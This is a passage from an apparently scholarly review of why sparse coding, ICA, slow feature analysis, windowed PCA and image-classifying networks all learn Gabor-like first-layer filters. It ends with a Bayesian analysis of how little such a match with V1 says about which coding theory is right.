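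In a second model, Hurri and Hyvärinen also let the strength of one filter's response predict the later strength of another's. The most strongly linked filters mostly had similar orientations and nearby positions, much like the simple cells whose outputs a complex cell is thought to pool.

### Same appearance, different computation

A grid of Berkes and Wiskott's units looks much like a grid of sparse coding elements, but the picture of a quadratic unit shows its preferred stimulus, not a filter. Shifting a grating by half a cycle reverses the sign of a Gabor filter's output but doesn't change an energy unit's output, so the phase in the picture is arbitrary. The energy unit also responds equally to a light spot and a dark spot in the same place, so subtracting one response from the other, which would reveal a simple cell's receptive field, would produce a blank map.

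So SFA agrees with sparse coding about the appearance of the units and disagrees about what they compute. V1 could also follow both principles. Berkes and Wiskott suggest that simple cells might develop through some other principle, with slowness then grouping them into complex cells. They show how the two levels could be related by writing a complex cell's output as a sum of squared subunits, y = Σₖ sₖ². Then

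⟨y(t)y(t − 1)⟩ = Σₖ ⟨sₖ²(t)sₖ²(t − 1)⟩ + Σₖ≠ₗ ⟨sₖ²(t)sₗ²(t − 1)⟩

The first sum is Hurri and Hyvärinen's objective with g(y) = y². The second rewards a strong response in one subunit followed by a strong response in another, as when a grating drifts from one filter to another a quarter cycle out of phase. But each unit in Berkes and Wiskott's simulation is equivalent to a network of 100 subunits, and typically only a few of these looked like simple cells. The match with SFA is therefore evidence about complex cells and does little to challenge sparse coding as an account of simple cells. Hurri and Hyvärinen's filters challenge it more directly, though the objective that produced them is also closer to sparseness.

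## The first layer of networks trained to label images

The methods described so far learn from images without labels. Since 2012, networks trained to name the object in a photograph have also produced Gabor-like filters in their first layer, although their training goal does not specify how to represent the image. Experiments with random labels and artificial images help separate the effect of the task from that of the photographs.

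### The 2012 ImageNet network

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection gathered from the web. Each first-layer filter in such a network covers a small window, and the network applies it at regular steps across the whole image. This network has 96 first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each has 363 weights. Seven more layers turn the filter outputs into a probability for each of 1,000 labels.

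Training maximizes the average log-probability of the correct label, and the objective has no term for sparseness, independence or reconstruction. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, but this penalizes large weights, not active units. Training does not reward having few active units in itself, though a defender of sparse coding could point to two features of the design. Response normalization makes strong responses compete by dividing each output by a number that grows with the outputs of other filters at the same position. Each unit also outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative.

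Krizhevsky and colleagues subtracted each pixel's average over the training set but did not whiten the photographs. The network still learned "frequency- and orientation-selective kernels" (filters), along with blobs of colour. They printed all 96 filters but did not count the two kinds or compare the filters with recordings from cells, so the resemblance to V1 is again a judgement by eye.

Krizhevsky and colleagues' network was too large for the memory of one graphics processor, so they put half the filters on each of two processors, which exchanged data only at certain layers. In the first layer, the 48 filters on one processor largely ignored colour, while most of the 48 on the other were specific to colour. This division appeared in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, and they attribute it to the restricted connections between the processors. A pattern that recurs in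 every run can therefore result from how the network was divided across the hardware.

### First layers that transfer

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) write in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that networks trained on photographs all tend to learn first-layer features that resemble Gabor filters or blobs of colour. Their examples include a supervised classifier, an unsupervised model of probability density and an unsupervised model with sparse representations. They call these features general because they seem to appear regardless of the cost function or the set of photographs.

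"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" says that Gabor-like filters are so common in the first layer that any other result makes people suspect "poorly chosen hyperparameters or a software bug". This suspicion also suggests a bias. If researchers adjust their settings until the familiar filters appear, published networks will look more alike than the training methods alone would make them.

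To measure generality, Yosinski and colleagues randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. With one or two copied layers, the new network was almost as accurate as the original B network, which labelled 62.5% of images correctly. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven. Some of this loss also occurred when they copied layers from the B network itself, because the new upper layers could not relearn how to work with the frozen ones.

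This experiment measures how useful a layer is, and two layers with quite different filters could be equally useful. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random, frozen filters in the first layer, and the deep ones performed about as well as networks that learned all their layers. Yosinski and colleagues, however, found that random lower layers did worse than trained ones on ImageNet. The difference may lie in how much information the filters keep. A typical small network has 64 filters for windows of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers, so even random filters can preserve nearly everything. The ImageNet network had 96 filters for windows of 11 by 11 pixels, or 363 numbers, so random filters are bound to lose some of the input.

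*Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes the opposite constraint, in which the filters must be Gabor functions. It reports accuracy close to that of standard networks, and sometimes better. Gabor filters are therefore good enough for labelling images, but on small images random filters can be too. This makes it hard to argue that networks learn Gabor-like filters because the task requires them.

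### How an error signal builds a filter

Backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. Let u = **w** · **x** be a filter's output for one patch. The filter affects the loss L only through its outputs, so by the chain rule

∂L/∂**w** = Σ δ**x**, with δ = ∂L/∂u

where the sum runs over all positions in all the images of a batch. Each update subtracts a small multiple of this sum from the filter. If a stronger response to a patch with a vertical edge would have lowered the loss, δ is negative and the update adds some of that edge to the filter.

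The finished filter is a weighted sum of image patches, plus whatever remains of its random starting weights. The labels affect only how much each patch counts in that sum. Sparse coding and Sanger's rule for PCA also change a filter or dictionary element by adding patches, after subtracting the part of each patch that the current code already reconstructs.

Convolution imposes some of the properties that sparse coding has to learn. A filter cannot extend beyond its window, so its locality is at least partly assumed, as with Sanger's blocks. The network applies each filter at every position, so it does not need separate filters for the same edge in different places. Convolution does not impose an orientation or a preference for particular frequencies.

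### Random labels

If the task shapes the filters, training on meaningless labels should change them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gave each image a random label, which a large enough network can still memorize. They proved that if the input is Gaussian and the random starting weights favour no direction, the covariance matrix of the learned filters has the same principal components as that of the input.

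The proof uses symmetry. For any two principal components with different variances, reversing the sign of every input's coefficient along the first does not change the distribution of Gaussian data. The random labels are unrelated to the input, and the starting weights are equally likely with either sign along that component. Training is therefore as likely to produce a filter as the same filter with its first coefficient reversed. This means the average product of a filter's coefficients along the two components equals its own negative, so it must be zero. The two coefficients are therefore uncorrelated in the filters, as they are in the data.

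Chowers and Weiss worked out how strongly the filters should respond to each component, for a linear network with one hidden layer that averages its filter outputs over the image and minimizes squared error. They assume that the labels have no real correlation with any component. A finite training set still contains accidental correlations, and their typical size is proportional to √v, where v is the variance of the patches along that component. Gradient descent moves the filters towards the least-squares solution, which is the correlation divided by v, and so proportional to 1/√v. It gets there fastest where v is large. After t updates with step size η, the sensitivity to a component is, up to a constant factor,

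e = (1 − (1 − ηv)ᵗ) / √v

The ring of four pixels from the discussion of PCA had components with variances 2.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With η = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Updates | Uniform brightness (v = 2.2) | One light and one dark half (v = 0.8) | Alternating pixels (v = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 1.12 | 2.24 |

At first the filters respond most to uniform brightness. After 20 updates they respond most to the middle component, a simple edge. With unlimited training they would whiten the input. A preference for intermediate frequencies, which the usual description calls "band-pass", can therefore depend on when training stops.

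To test this on real networks, Chowers and Weiss measured the combined sensitivity of all first-layer filters to each principal component of the patches, which they call the energy profile. On CIFAR-10, the profiles had the following correlations:

- 0.99 between networks with different random starting weights
- 0.87 between two different architectures
- 0.90 between networks trained on true and on random labels
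- about −0.1 between a trained network and its own starting weights

The formula correlated at 0.9 or above with profiles from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of face photographs. The number of updates was chosen to give the best fit, and real networks are not linear, but the fit makes it plausible that patch variances and gradient descent largely determine the profile.

The trained filters also removed some of the redundancy in the photographs. The correlation between colour values ten pixels apart was above 0.5, and it fell to around 0.2 for the filter outputs. Random filters left it almost unchanged. Barlow's theory predicts such a reduction when the goal is to remove redundancy, but these networks were trained only to label images. Chowers and Weiss add that there would be no reason to expect the same profile if the networks were trained by some other search over the weights, because random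 first-layer filters reach an equally low loss.

Labels can still affect the first layer if they depend on individual principal components of the patches. In another experiment, Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by their energy along one component, split them in that order into ten equal groups, and used the groups as labels. The correlation between the first layer's profile and the random-label profile then fell to about zero. Ordinary object labels have almost no correlation with the individual components, which would explain why replacing them with random labels changes so little.

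None of this shows that random labels produce Gabor-like filters, because the energy profile stays the same under any rotation that mixes the filters. The ICA filters and random whitening filters that Eichhorn and colleagues compared would have identical profiles, although only the ICA filters are oriented. Explaining orientation therefore requires something besides the profile, such as the nonlinearity of the units, which is central to Brito and Gerstner's theory.

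Two groups printed filters from networks trained on random labels. Maennel and colleagues trained 70 networks on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and showed a random selection of the 5-by-5 filters. They describe the alignment with the patches as "visually non-obvious" in individual filters, and it becomes visible only in the principal components of the whole population. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) printed filters learned from true and random labels side by side. They take the filters as support for the idea that networks use patterns shared between images even when the labels are random, but do not describe them as Gabor-like.

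The exact shapes of such filters may matter little to their usefulness. Maennel and colleagues found that a network first trained on random labels often learns a second task faster. When they replaced the pretrained filters in a small network with random draws from a Gaussian distribution of the same covariance, they recovered almost all of the gain. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that perfectly memorize the same random labels still differ substantially in their behaviour on new images, depending on their starting weights.

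### Images that are not photographs

*Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021) describes networks trained to classify computer-generated fractals instead of photographs, and shows their first-layer filters next to those learned from photographs. The filters learned from fractals are clearly different. The comparison includes networks trained on two labelled sets of photographs, ImageNet and Places, and one trained by a clustering method that needs no human labels. If the fractal network learned different filters because its images were different, then Yosinski and colleagues' claim of generality holds for photographs but not for every kind of image.

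The fractal network was still a useful starting point for learning to recognize real objects. It did better than a network pretrained on ImageNet on some categories, especially those with recursive patterns, such as keyboards or maple trees. A first layer can evidently be useful without filters like those learned from photographs.

Vision transformers, a newer kind of network, cut an image into patches and first apply a set of linear filters to each patch. The filters in this step, called the patch embedding, are also sums of patches weighted by error signals. *Can Vision Transformers Learn without Natural Images?* (2021) extends the fractal experiment to these networks. The earlier fractals were grey, and a colour version led the network to acquire features related to colour. This result concerns the network's features in general, so we cannot tell from it whether the patch embedding contained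 oriented filters.

Fractals have a lot of structure. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) compares other artificial sources, including "dead leaves" (random shapes that overlap like fallen leaves) and pictures from image generators with random weights. It scores the trained networks on other tasks. A good score is evidence that artificial images can teach a network something useful, but a network can score well without Gabor-like filters, as happened with fractals.

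### Edge detectors as evidence for universal features

Olah and colleagues (2020) draw a more positive conclusion from the recurrence of these filters. They cite edge detectors that appear in many networks as evidence that features are universal, meaning that different networks form much the same features. They were trying to reverse engineer InceptionV1, a network that labels images, by working out what its individual neurons respond to.

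The argument for universality can succeed even if every argument from the filters to a particular coding theory fails. Suppose that ten networks with ten different objectives all learn edge detectors from photographs. Each result supports the claim that such networks tend to learn edge detectors, because each could have contradicted it. But the results don't favor the claim that V1 follows the third objective over its rivals, because the other nine objectives lead to the same filters. An eleventh objective that also led to them would strengthen the case for universality and make the filters even less useful for choosing between objectives.

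The ten tests are weaker evidence if the networks share more than the photographs they were trained on. Most of the networks also use gradient descent and convolution, and Chowers and Weiss's results suggest that gradient descent is partly responsible for the frequencies the filters respond to most strongly. The fractal results also limit the claim to certain kinds of image. The recurrence of these filters supports the conclusion that networks trained in this way on photographs learn similar filters. A further argument would be needed to show that images are really made of these components.

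Edge detectors are also an easy case for universality, because the first layer works directly on the pixels. In Yosinski and colleagues' experiment, features in higher layers were more specific to their task, so we cannot assume that these features recur just because edge detectors do.

It is also harder to tell in higher layers whether two networks have the same feature. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other does not. These units often respond at the boundary of an object, so someone who looked at a few typical images could mistake them for boundary detectors, but they also respond to a change in detail where there is no boundary. The article uses tuning curves, as physiologists do, to measure how the response changes as one property of the stimulus varies. These curves are a better basis for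 comparing networks than pictures of the units' preferred stimuli.

Single neurons may not be the right things to compare, either. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders to reconstruct the activity of InceptionV1's early layers from a few active units, called latents. One second-layer neuron, which Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorize, separated into latents for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. If a feature can be spread over several neurons, two networks might share it without having any matching neurons. Gorton presents these latents as examples, not as a systematic survey. Sparse autoencoders are a variant of Olshausen and Field's dictionary learning, so some of the Gabor-like structure could come from the autoencoders rather than from InceptionV1.

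## Why different objectives reach the same filters

Sparse coding, ICA and several models of synaptic change have different starting points but lead to nearly the same learning step, which Brito and Gerstner call nonlinear Hebbian learning. On whitened photographs, this step produces localized, oriented filters for a wide range of nonlinearities. This explains much of the agreement between methods, but it does not explain the filters from windowed PCA, slow feature analysis or training on labels. For those, we can mostly just look for what they have in common with the other methods.

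### One rule for changing the weights

Consider a model neuron that receives the pixel values **x** through connections with weights **w**. Its firing rate is y = g(**w** · **x**), where g is usually zero below some threshold and rises above it. In a Hebbian rule, each weight changes in proportion to its own input multiplied by some function h of the firing rate. Together these give

Δ**w** ∝ **x** h(g(**w** · **x**)) = **x** f(**w** · **x**)

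The neuron's response curve and the plasticity rule affect learning only through their combined function f, so a linear neuron with a nonlinear plasticity rule can learn exactly the same filter as a nonlinear neuron with a linear plasticity rule.

Brito and Gerstner worked out f by combining a detailed model of a spiking cortical neuron with a plasticity model fitted to data from visual cortex. The model neuron starts to fire when its input current exceeds 0.08 nanoamperes, and its rate then rises roughly linearly with the current. In the plasticity model, connections weaken if the neuron fires at less than about 22 spikes per second and strengthen if it fires faster. The resulting f, which they call a quadratic rectifier, is zero up to 0.08 nanoamperes, negative from there to 0.23, and positive and increasingly steep above that. An older plasticity model by Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro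 fits the same framework, although its boundary between weakening and strengthening moves slowly with the neuron's average activity.

The rule also searches for a direction in the data. Let F be the integral of f. The search is for the filter of length one that maximizes the average ⟨F(**w** · **x**)⟩. By the chain rule, the gradient of this average is ⟨**x** f(**w** · **x**)⟩, so each update is a small step up this gradient. The length must stay fixed because otherwise the average could often rise just because the weights grow. Statisticians call this projection pursuit, a search for a direction along which the data have an interesting distribution, where F defines what counts as interesting. If f(u) = u, the average is half the variance of the output, and the search finds the first principal component.

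### Sparse coding and ICA as special cases

Take sparse coding with a single dictionary element **w** of length one and a coefficient y that cannot be negative. The cost for one patch is

E = ½|**x** − y**w**|² + λS(y)

When the best coefficient is above zero, the derivative of E with respect to y is zero there, which gives

y + λS′(y) = **w** · **x**

Solving this for y gives a response curve y = g(**w** · **x**) that depends on the penalty. For S(y) = y, the response is **w** · **x** − λ if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The next step holds y fixed and moves **w** downhill:

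Δ**w** ∝ (**x** − y**w**)y = **x**y − y²**w**

The last term points along **w**, so it would change only the filter's length, which is fixed. Dropping it leaves **x** g(**w** · **x**), the nonlinear Hebbian rule with f = g.

We can check this by substituting the best y into the cost. With u = **w** · **x** and the penalty S(y) = y, the cost becomes ½|**x**|² − ½(u − λ)² if u is above λ, and ½|**x**|² otherwise. Since |**x**|² does not depend on the filter, minimizing the sparse coding cost is the same as maximizing the average of F(u), where F(u) is ½(u − λ)² above λ and 0 otherwise.

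In ICA the neuron is linear and the plasticity rule is nonlinear. Bell and Sejnowski's update was ΔW ∝ (I + (1 − 2**y**)**u**ᵀ)W. If the patches are white and W is a rotation, then **u**ᵀW = **x**ᵀ, and the update for filter i becomes

Δ**w**ᵢ ∝ **w**ᵢ − tanh(uᵢ/2) **x**

Again the first term affects only the length. This is the nonlinear Hebbian rule with f(u) = −tanh(u/2), an S-shaped curve turned upside down.

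A network of several units needs some form of competition, or the units could all learn the same filter. In sparse coding, each unit in effect applies the rule to whatever part of the patch the other units have not reconstructed. Brito and Gerstner simplified this in their simulations by using inhibitory connections that grow between units with correlated activity and by leaving out one term of the weight update. They say the omission has no theoretical justification, but it made no qualitative difference to the filters. The equivalence is therefore exact for one unit, but their results for larger networks rest partly on simulation.

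K-means nearly fits the same form. In the spherical version, each patch **x** contributes s**x** to its nearest new centroid, where s is the patch's coefficient, and nothing to the others. Each centroid is the sum of these contributions, rescaled to length one. This resembles a function f that is linear above a threshold, except that the threshold depends on the other centroids. Brito and Gerstner offer their theory as a plausible explanation of why the five algorithms of Saxe and colleagues gave comparable results.

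### Five nonlinearities on the same photographs

To test how much the choice of f matters, Brito and Gerstner took a million patches of 16 by 16 pixels from Olshausen and Field's photographs and whitened them. They then computed ⟨F(**w** · **x**)⟩ for five nonlinearities:

- the quadratic rectifier
- a linear rectifier, which follows from the penalty |s|
- the response curve that follows from the penalty log(1 + s²)
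- the response curve that follows from the L0 penalty
- the negative S-shaped curve of ICA

The candidate filters included a random pattern, an edge-like wave spanning the whole patch, a centre-surround pattern and a small Gabor function. The Gabor function scored highest with all five nonlinearities.

The scores for each nonlinearity were rescaled so that the best candidate got 1 and the worst got 0. The same candidate scores best for all five nonlinearities, but the rescaled scores don't show by how much. Its margin could be as small as the advantage Eichhorn and colleagues measured for ICA.

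The list of candidates might also have omitted a better filter, so Brito and Gerstner ran the learning rule itself from random starting weights. They used ten functions (the five above and five others) and the negative of each. The original five, u³ and −sin(u) all produced localized, oriented filters, while the negatives of these seven produced patterns that looked random.

The other three functions were exceptions. The linear function f(u) = u gives every filter the same score on whitened patches. The remaining two, −cos(u) and a function that is zero for |u| < 2 and |u| − 2 beyond, are symmetric, meaning f(u) = f(−u), so F is antisymmetric. If every patch were as likely as its negative, the positive and negative values of F would cancel and every filter would score zero. Photographs are not completely symmetric in this sense, and these two functions did produce localized filters, but the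 filters had no orientation.

### The selectivity index

Brito and Gerstner explain which functions work by comparing two distributions with the same variance. One is a Gaussian. The other is a Laplacian, whose density falls off as exp(−√2|u|) when its variance is 1, so it has heavier tails. The selectivity index of a function is

SI = (⟨F(l)⟩ − ⟨F(g)⟩)/σ_F

where l is a Laplacian variable, g is a Gaussian variable, and σ_F is a positive number that puts different functions on a common scale. Only the sign matters here. A positive index means that the search favours heavy tails. For four simple choices of F, the averages are:

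| F(u) | f(u) | Laplacian | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| u⁴ | 4u³ | 6 | 3 |
| Absolute value of u | +1 or −1, the sign of u | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| u² | 2u | 1 | 1 |
| (u − 1)² above 1, otherwise 0 | 2(u − 1) above 1, otherwise 0 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Maximizing u⁴ leads towards heavy tails because it is a search for high kurtosis. Maximizing the absolute value leads away from them, so finding heavy tails requires flipping the sign of f. The flipped function is a step from +1 down to −1, and ICA's −tanh(u/2) is a smooth version of it. For u² the two averages are equal, which is why the linear function leads neither towards heavy tails nor away from them. The last row is the sparse coding example with λ = 1, apart from a constant factor. If its threshold were 0 instead of 1, both averages would be 0.5 and it too would lead in neither direction.

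Reversing the sign of f reverses the sign of the index, so unless the index is zero, either f or its negative favours heavy tails. In this sense, about half of all functions are suitable. They include u raised to any power above 1, with the output set to zero for negative u. A quadratic rectifier that starts at u = 1 is suitable only if it turns positive below about u = 3.5. When it turned positive above that value, it learned random-looking patterns.

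Nothing in the index is specific to edges. Favoring heavy-tailed outputs leads to Gabor-like filters because localized, oriented filters have especially heavy-tailed outputs on photographs, as Field had shown. The same functions lead to different filters when the input is different. When Brito and Gerstner used recordings of speech, the learned filters responded to a limited range of frequencies over a short time, and all five nonlinearities again gave them higher scores than either a random pattern or a wave.

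The comparison with a Gaussian also leaves out data that, after whitening, have equally heavy tails in every direction. On such data, every filter scores the same under any f, whatever the selectivity index of f. This happens when the probability of a patch depends only on its overall contrast, as in the simple model that Eichhorn and colleagues fitted to photographs. Their model fitted better than ICA, so much of the heavy-tailed behaviour of photographs seems to be common to all filters. Finding edges depends on the remaining part, which differs between filters.

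### Whitening and the number of units

A single unit learned a localized, oriented filter in these experiments, so learning one requires neither an overcomplete dictionary nor a population with few active cells. Brito and Gerstner distinguish two meanings of sparseness. The output of one neuron can have a heavy-tailed distribution over time, or a population can fire at low rates. Their rule depends on the heavy-tailed distribution and doesn't restrict how often the neuron fires.

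Competition between units makes their filters more varied. For all five nonlinearities, the best Gabor functions were about 3 to 4 pixels wide, scored equally well at any position except near the border, and were horizontal or vertical. Units trained alone mostly learned these orientations, at random positions. When 50 units competed, their filters spread over different positions, and some had other orientations. With 1,000 units, the filters covered the full range of positions and orientations and varied more in size.

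The L0 penalty led to somewhat shorter filters than the other nonlinearities, but changing the number of units or the whitening had a larger effect. In other simulations, Brito and Gerstner replaced exact whitening with the filter that Olshausen and Field used, which assumes that the spectrum declines slightly less steeply than it does in these photographs. This left some extra variance at low frequencies. Small networks then learned patterns that covered most of the patch, much like principal components, and smaller filters appeared only with 1,000 units.

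A single unit is enough to learn a Gabor-like filter if the whitening is exact, but many competing units may be necessary if it is incomplete. Brito and Gerstner think the input to the visual cortex is unlikely to be perfectly white. They recommend that anyone comparing the detailed shapes of model filters with recordings look at preprocessing and network size before crediting the model's objective.

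### Where the theory stops

Windowed PCA uses the same update with f(u) = u, but it depends on the pairwise correlations that whitening removes, so the selectivity index cannot explain its edge detectors. Brito and Gerstner mention that local receptive fields could also result from the restricted reach of a cell's connections, which is unrelated to higher-order statistics.

The rule also uses only one patch at a time. Slow feature analysis compares successive frames, so we cannot write its objective as an average of F(**w** · **x**) over single patches. Hurri and Hyvärinen's objective for video also compares frames, but at very short delays it can approach a sum of fourth powers, which is projection pursuit with f proportional to u³.

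In a network trained on labels, the error signal that multiplies each patch depends on the label and all the later layers, as well as on the filter's own output. We therefore cannot write the signal as a fixed function f of that output and compute the selectivity index of f.

### Later theories of localized filters

Several newer studies examine why supervised networks learn local filters when nothing in the objective requires them. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) used networks in which each hidden unit receives the whole image, so convolution could not impose locality. They made artificial images by smoothing Gaussian noise and passing each pixel through an S-shaped function, which turns gradual transitions into sharp borders. The networks had to distinguish images with short-range correlations from images with longer-range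 ones.

With 100 hidden units, the network was right more than 98% of the time. About half the units had localized filters, and the rest had waves across the whole image. Ingrosso and Goldt then replaced the images with Gaussian images with the same covariance. The network did almost as well, but no localized filters appeared.

Whether a learned filter becomes local has been traced to a single term in the learning rule. If a unit's response includes a cubic part, its average update contains averages of products of four pixels. Pairwise correlations account for some of each average, and the remainder, called the fourth-order cumulant, is zero for Gaussian images. When the cumulant was removed from the equation for one neuron, the neuron's filter no longer became local. Nonlinear Hebbian learning is closely related, since applying a curved function f to the neuron's summed input also makes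 the update depend on more than pairs of pixels.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived a more specific condition for the same task. They considered one unit that outputs zero when its weighted sum of the pixels is negative. Early in training, the push on each pixel's weight depends on the correlation a between that pixel and the weighted sum, while a second term mainly limits the overall size of the weights. If every pixel is +1 or −1, the push is the error function erf(a/√(2(1 − a²))). Raising a from 0.1 to 0.8, a factor of 8, raises the push from 0.08 to 0.82, a factor of about 10. Weights that are already strong in one neighbourhood therefore grow disproportionately, and the filter becomes local. For Gaussian pixels, the push is exactly proportional to a, so strong weights lose this advantage.

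More generally, they found that filters become local if the distribution of single pixel values has clearly negative excess kurtosis, as when values cluster at two extremes. With positive excess kurtosis, the filters became waves instead. In 26 of 28 simulations with two-valued pixels, their equation also predicted exactly where in the image the filter would settle.

This condition differs from that of ICA. On artificial data whose pixels had an excess kurtosis of 7.66, ICA learned localized filters, although the theory predicts that the supervised unit would not. Lufkin and colleagues also tested data whose probability contours are ellipses. The unit's filter became a wave even when its output had infinite kurtosis, so heavy-tailed outputs do not guarantee a local filter. They suggest using natural images to follow up the disagreement with ICA. Their model does not produce oriented filters,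 and they point to work by Karklin and Simoncelli that ties orientation to the presence of noise.

In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected networks to classify small ImageNet photographs. They removed the weakest 30% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again, for ten rounds of pruning. The 2.8% of weights that remained tended to cluster in small regions of the image. When the networks instead learned from Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance, the remaining weights had no obvious structure, so the photographs' spectrum alone was not enough to produce the clusters with this procedure. The patterns that survived in the networks trained on photographs differed in detail from ICA filters.

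The evidence is less direct for convolutional networks. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) tracked the first layers of three networks during training on ImageNet. The average kurtosis of the filter outputs rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 steps. They show that Gabor-like filters formed during the same period in one of the networks, AlexNet. They see this as a sign that ICA can serve as a simple model of what such networks learn. However, Gabor-like filters have heavy-tailed outputs on photographs, so kurtosis would have risen whatever caused the filters to form.

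Ricci and colleagues also suggest why so many methods find these filters easily. On artificial data with d inputs and one hidden non-Gaussian direction, a popular ICA algorithm needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find that direction. On ImageNet patches, about d² samples were enough to find a non-Gaussian direction, which they attribute to how strongly photographs depart from a Gaussian. For patches of 16 by 16 grey pixels, ignoring constant factors, d⁴ is about 4.3 billion samples and d² is 65,536.

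A newer theory links supervised training to PCA instead. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, analysed networks that start from very small weights and train one layer at a time. Apart from a part that depends on the plain correlation between input and label, the filters at first grow along the leading eigenvectors of

C = (1/n) Σ y **x****x**ᵀ

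where y is the label, coded as a number with mean zero, and the sum runs over the n training examples. Without y, this would be the matrix that PCA uses. For a convolutional layer, **x** is a patch and the matrix is also an average over positions. If the statistics of each class are the same everywhere in the image, C has the same symmetry as the covariance matrix, and its eigenvectors should again be waves, cut off by the filter's window. This would make the first layer resemble windowed PCA more than ICA, at least early in training. The two accounts may apply to different stages, since Ingrosso and Goldt found that their network depended only on pairwise statistics at first and on higher-order ones later.

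### What the methods have in common

No single theory covers all the methods, but we can set them side by side:

| Method | Images that led to oriented units | What makes the units local | A nonlinear Hebbian rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding and ICA | Whitened photographs | Heavy tails | Yes |
| K-means | Whitened photographs | Components that are rarely active | Nearly |
| Windowed PCA | Photographs, line textures, smoothed noise | The window | Only the linear case |
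| Slow feature analysis | Moving photographs, or moving noise with the same spectrum | The patch border and the mix of movements | No |
| Hurri and Hyvärinen's objective | Natural video | Bursts of strong output | Only as the delay shrinks to zero |
| Networks trained on labels | Photographs | At least partly the filter's small window | No |

In nearly every case, the images were photographs or had a similar spectrum, and nearby pixels tended to be alike before any whitening. Each unit received input from a limited area. The image statistics were also roughly the same at every position, usually because the researchers cut patches from all over the images.

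Two quite different calculations can produce similar filters. Methods that use only pairwise correlations tend to find low-frequency waves, and a small window cuts these down to one or two stripes, which look much like a Gabor function. Methods that respond to heavy tails can find local filters without the window because the edges in photographs are local.

The shared conditions come from comparing a handful of methods, not from a proof. They are not sufficient to produce Gabor-like filters, since random whitening meets all of them and its filters have no recognizable structure. Brito and Gerstner's functions learned edges with their original sign but failed on the same patches when the sign was reversed. The objective therefore has some influence on the result, even though many objectives lead to the same filters.

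Contrastive learning, a common way to train networks without labels, is another exception. It trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) studied networks with one layer of filters, followed by squaring and averaging over the whole image. The alterations included shifts that wrap around the border, added noise, blur, and changes of brightness and contrast. They proved that the best filters are sinusoids for any set of images whose statistics don't depend on position, including pure noise. The networks they trained on several sets of images also learned sinusoids. The total strength of a wave in an image stays the same when the image shifts, so a sinusoidal filter gives a stable output without being local. A reasonable objective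 can therefore produce sinusoids from the same photographs that produce small edge detectors under sparse coding.

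## How much support a filter match gives a theory, and which tests do better

A match with V1 supports any one theory less than it first seemed to, because several rival theories produce the same filters. Rough numbers can illustrate how much support remains.

### Four theories and one match

Suppose that exactly one of four theories about V1 is true. V1 might be optimized for sparse activity, for independent outputs, or, as Hurri and Hyvärinen proposed, for responses whose strength persists over time. Or it might compress its input with global PCA, which uses principal components without a window. Before seeing any filters, we give each theory a 25% chance. Suppose also that the probability of getting Gabor-like filters is 0.9 under each of the first three theories and 0.05 under global PCA. These numbers are only illustrative.

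By Bayes' rule, we multiply each theory's starting chance by the probability of the match under that theory, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 100%:

| Theory | Before | Probability of a match | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 33% |
| ICA | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 33% |
| Coherence over time | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 33% |
| Global PCA | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 2% |

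The match nearly eliminates global PCA, whose odds against each of the others fall by a factor of 0.9/0.05, or 18. Among the other three the factor is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so their odds against each other stay the same. Someone who thought sparse coding twice as likely as ICA before the match should still think so. The probability of sparse coding rose from 25% to 33% only because that of global PCA fell. More matches of the same kind would add almost nothing, since three equally likely theories cannot each exceed a third.

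*Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons* describes the comparison with V1 as a way to screen proposed coding principles. The comparison rules out principles that fail it but doesn't rank the ones that pass.

Even this screening works only if a theory could have failed to produce Gabor-like filters. Suppose researchers who don't get such filters keep changing the whitening, or add a window, until they do. Global PCA then becomes windowed PCA, and its probability of producing a match rises from 0.05. If it reached 0.9, the same as for the other three theories, a match would leave all four at their prior probability of 25%.

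### What the match was worth in 1996

A defender of sparse coding can reply that the match was a risky prediction when Olshausen and Field made it, because nobody knew then how many other methods would also produce Gabor-like filters. Suppose a researcher in 1996 gave sparse coding a probability of 25%, global PCA 25%, and theories that nobody had yet worked out the remaining 50%. If the researcher guessed that a theory in this last group had a 10% chance of producing Gabor-like filters, the match would have raised the probability of sparse coding to 78%.

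Now suppose the other theories are developed, and they produce the filters with probability 0.9. The same calculation then gives sparse coding a probability of 33%. The result changed because the earlier guess about the alternatives was wrong, even though the photographs and the cells are the same.

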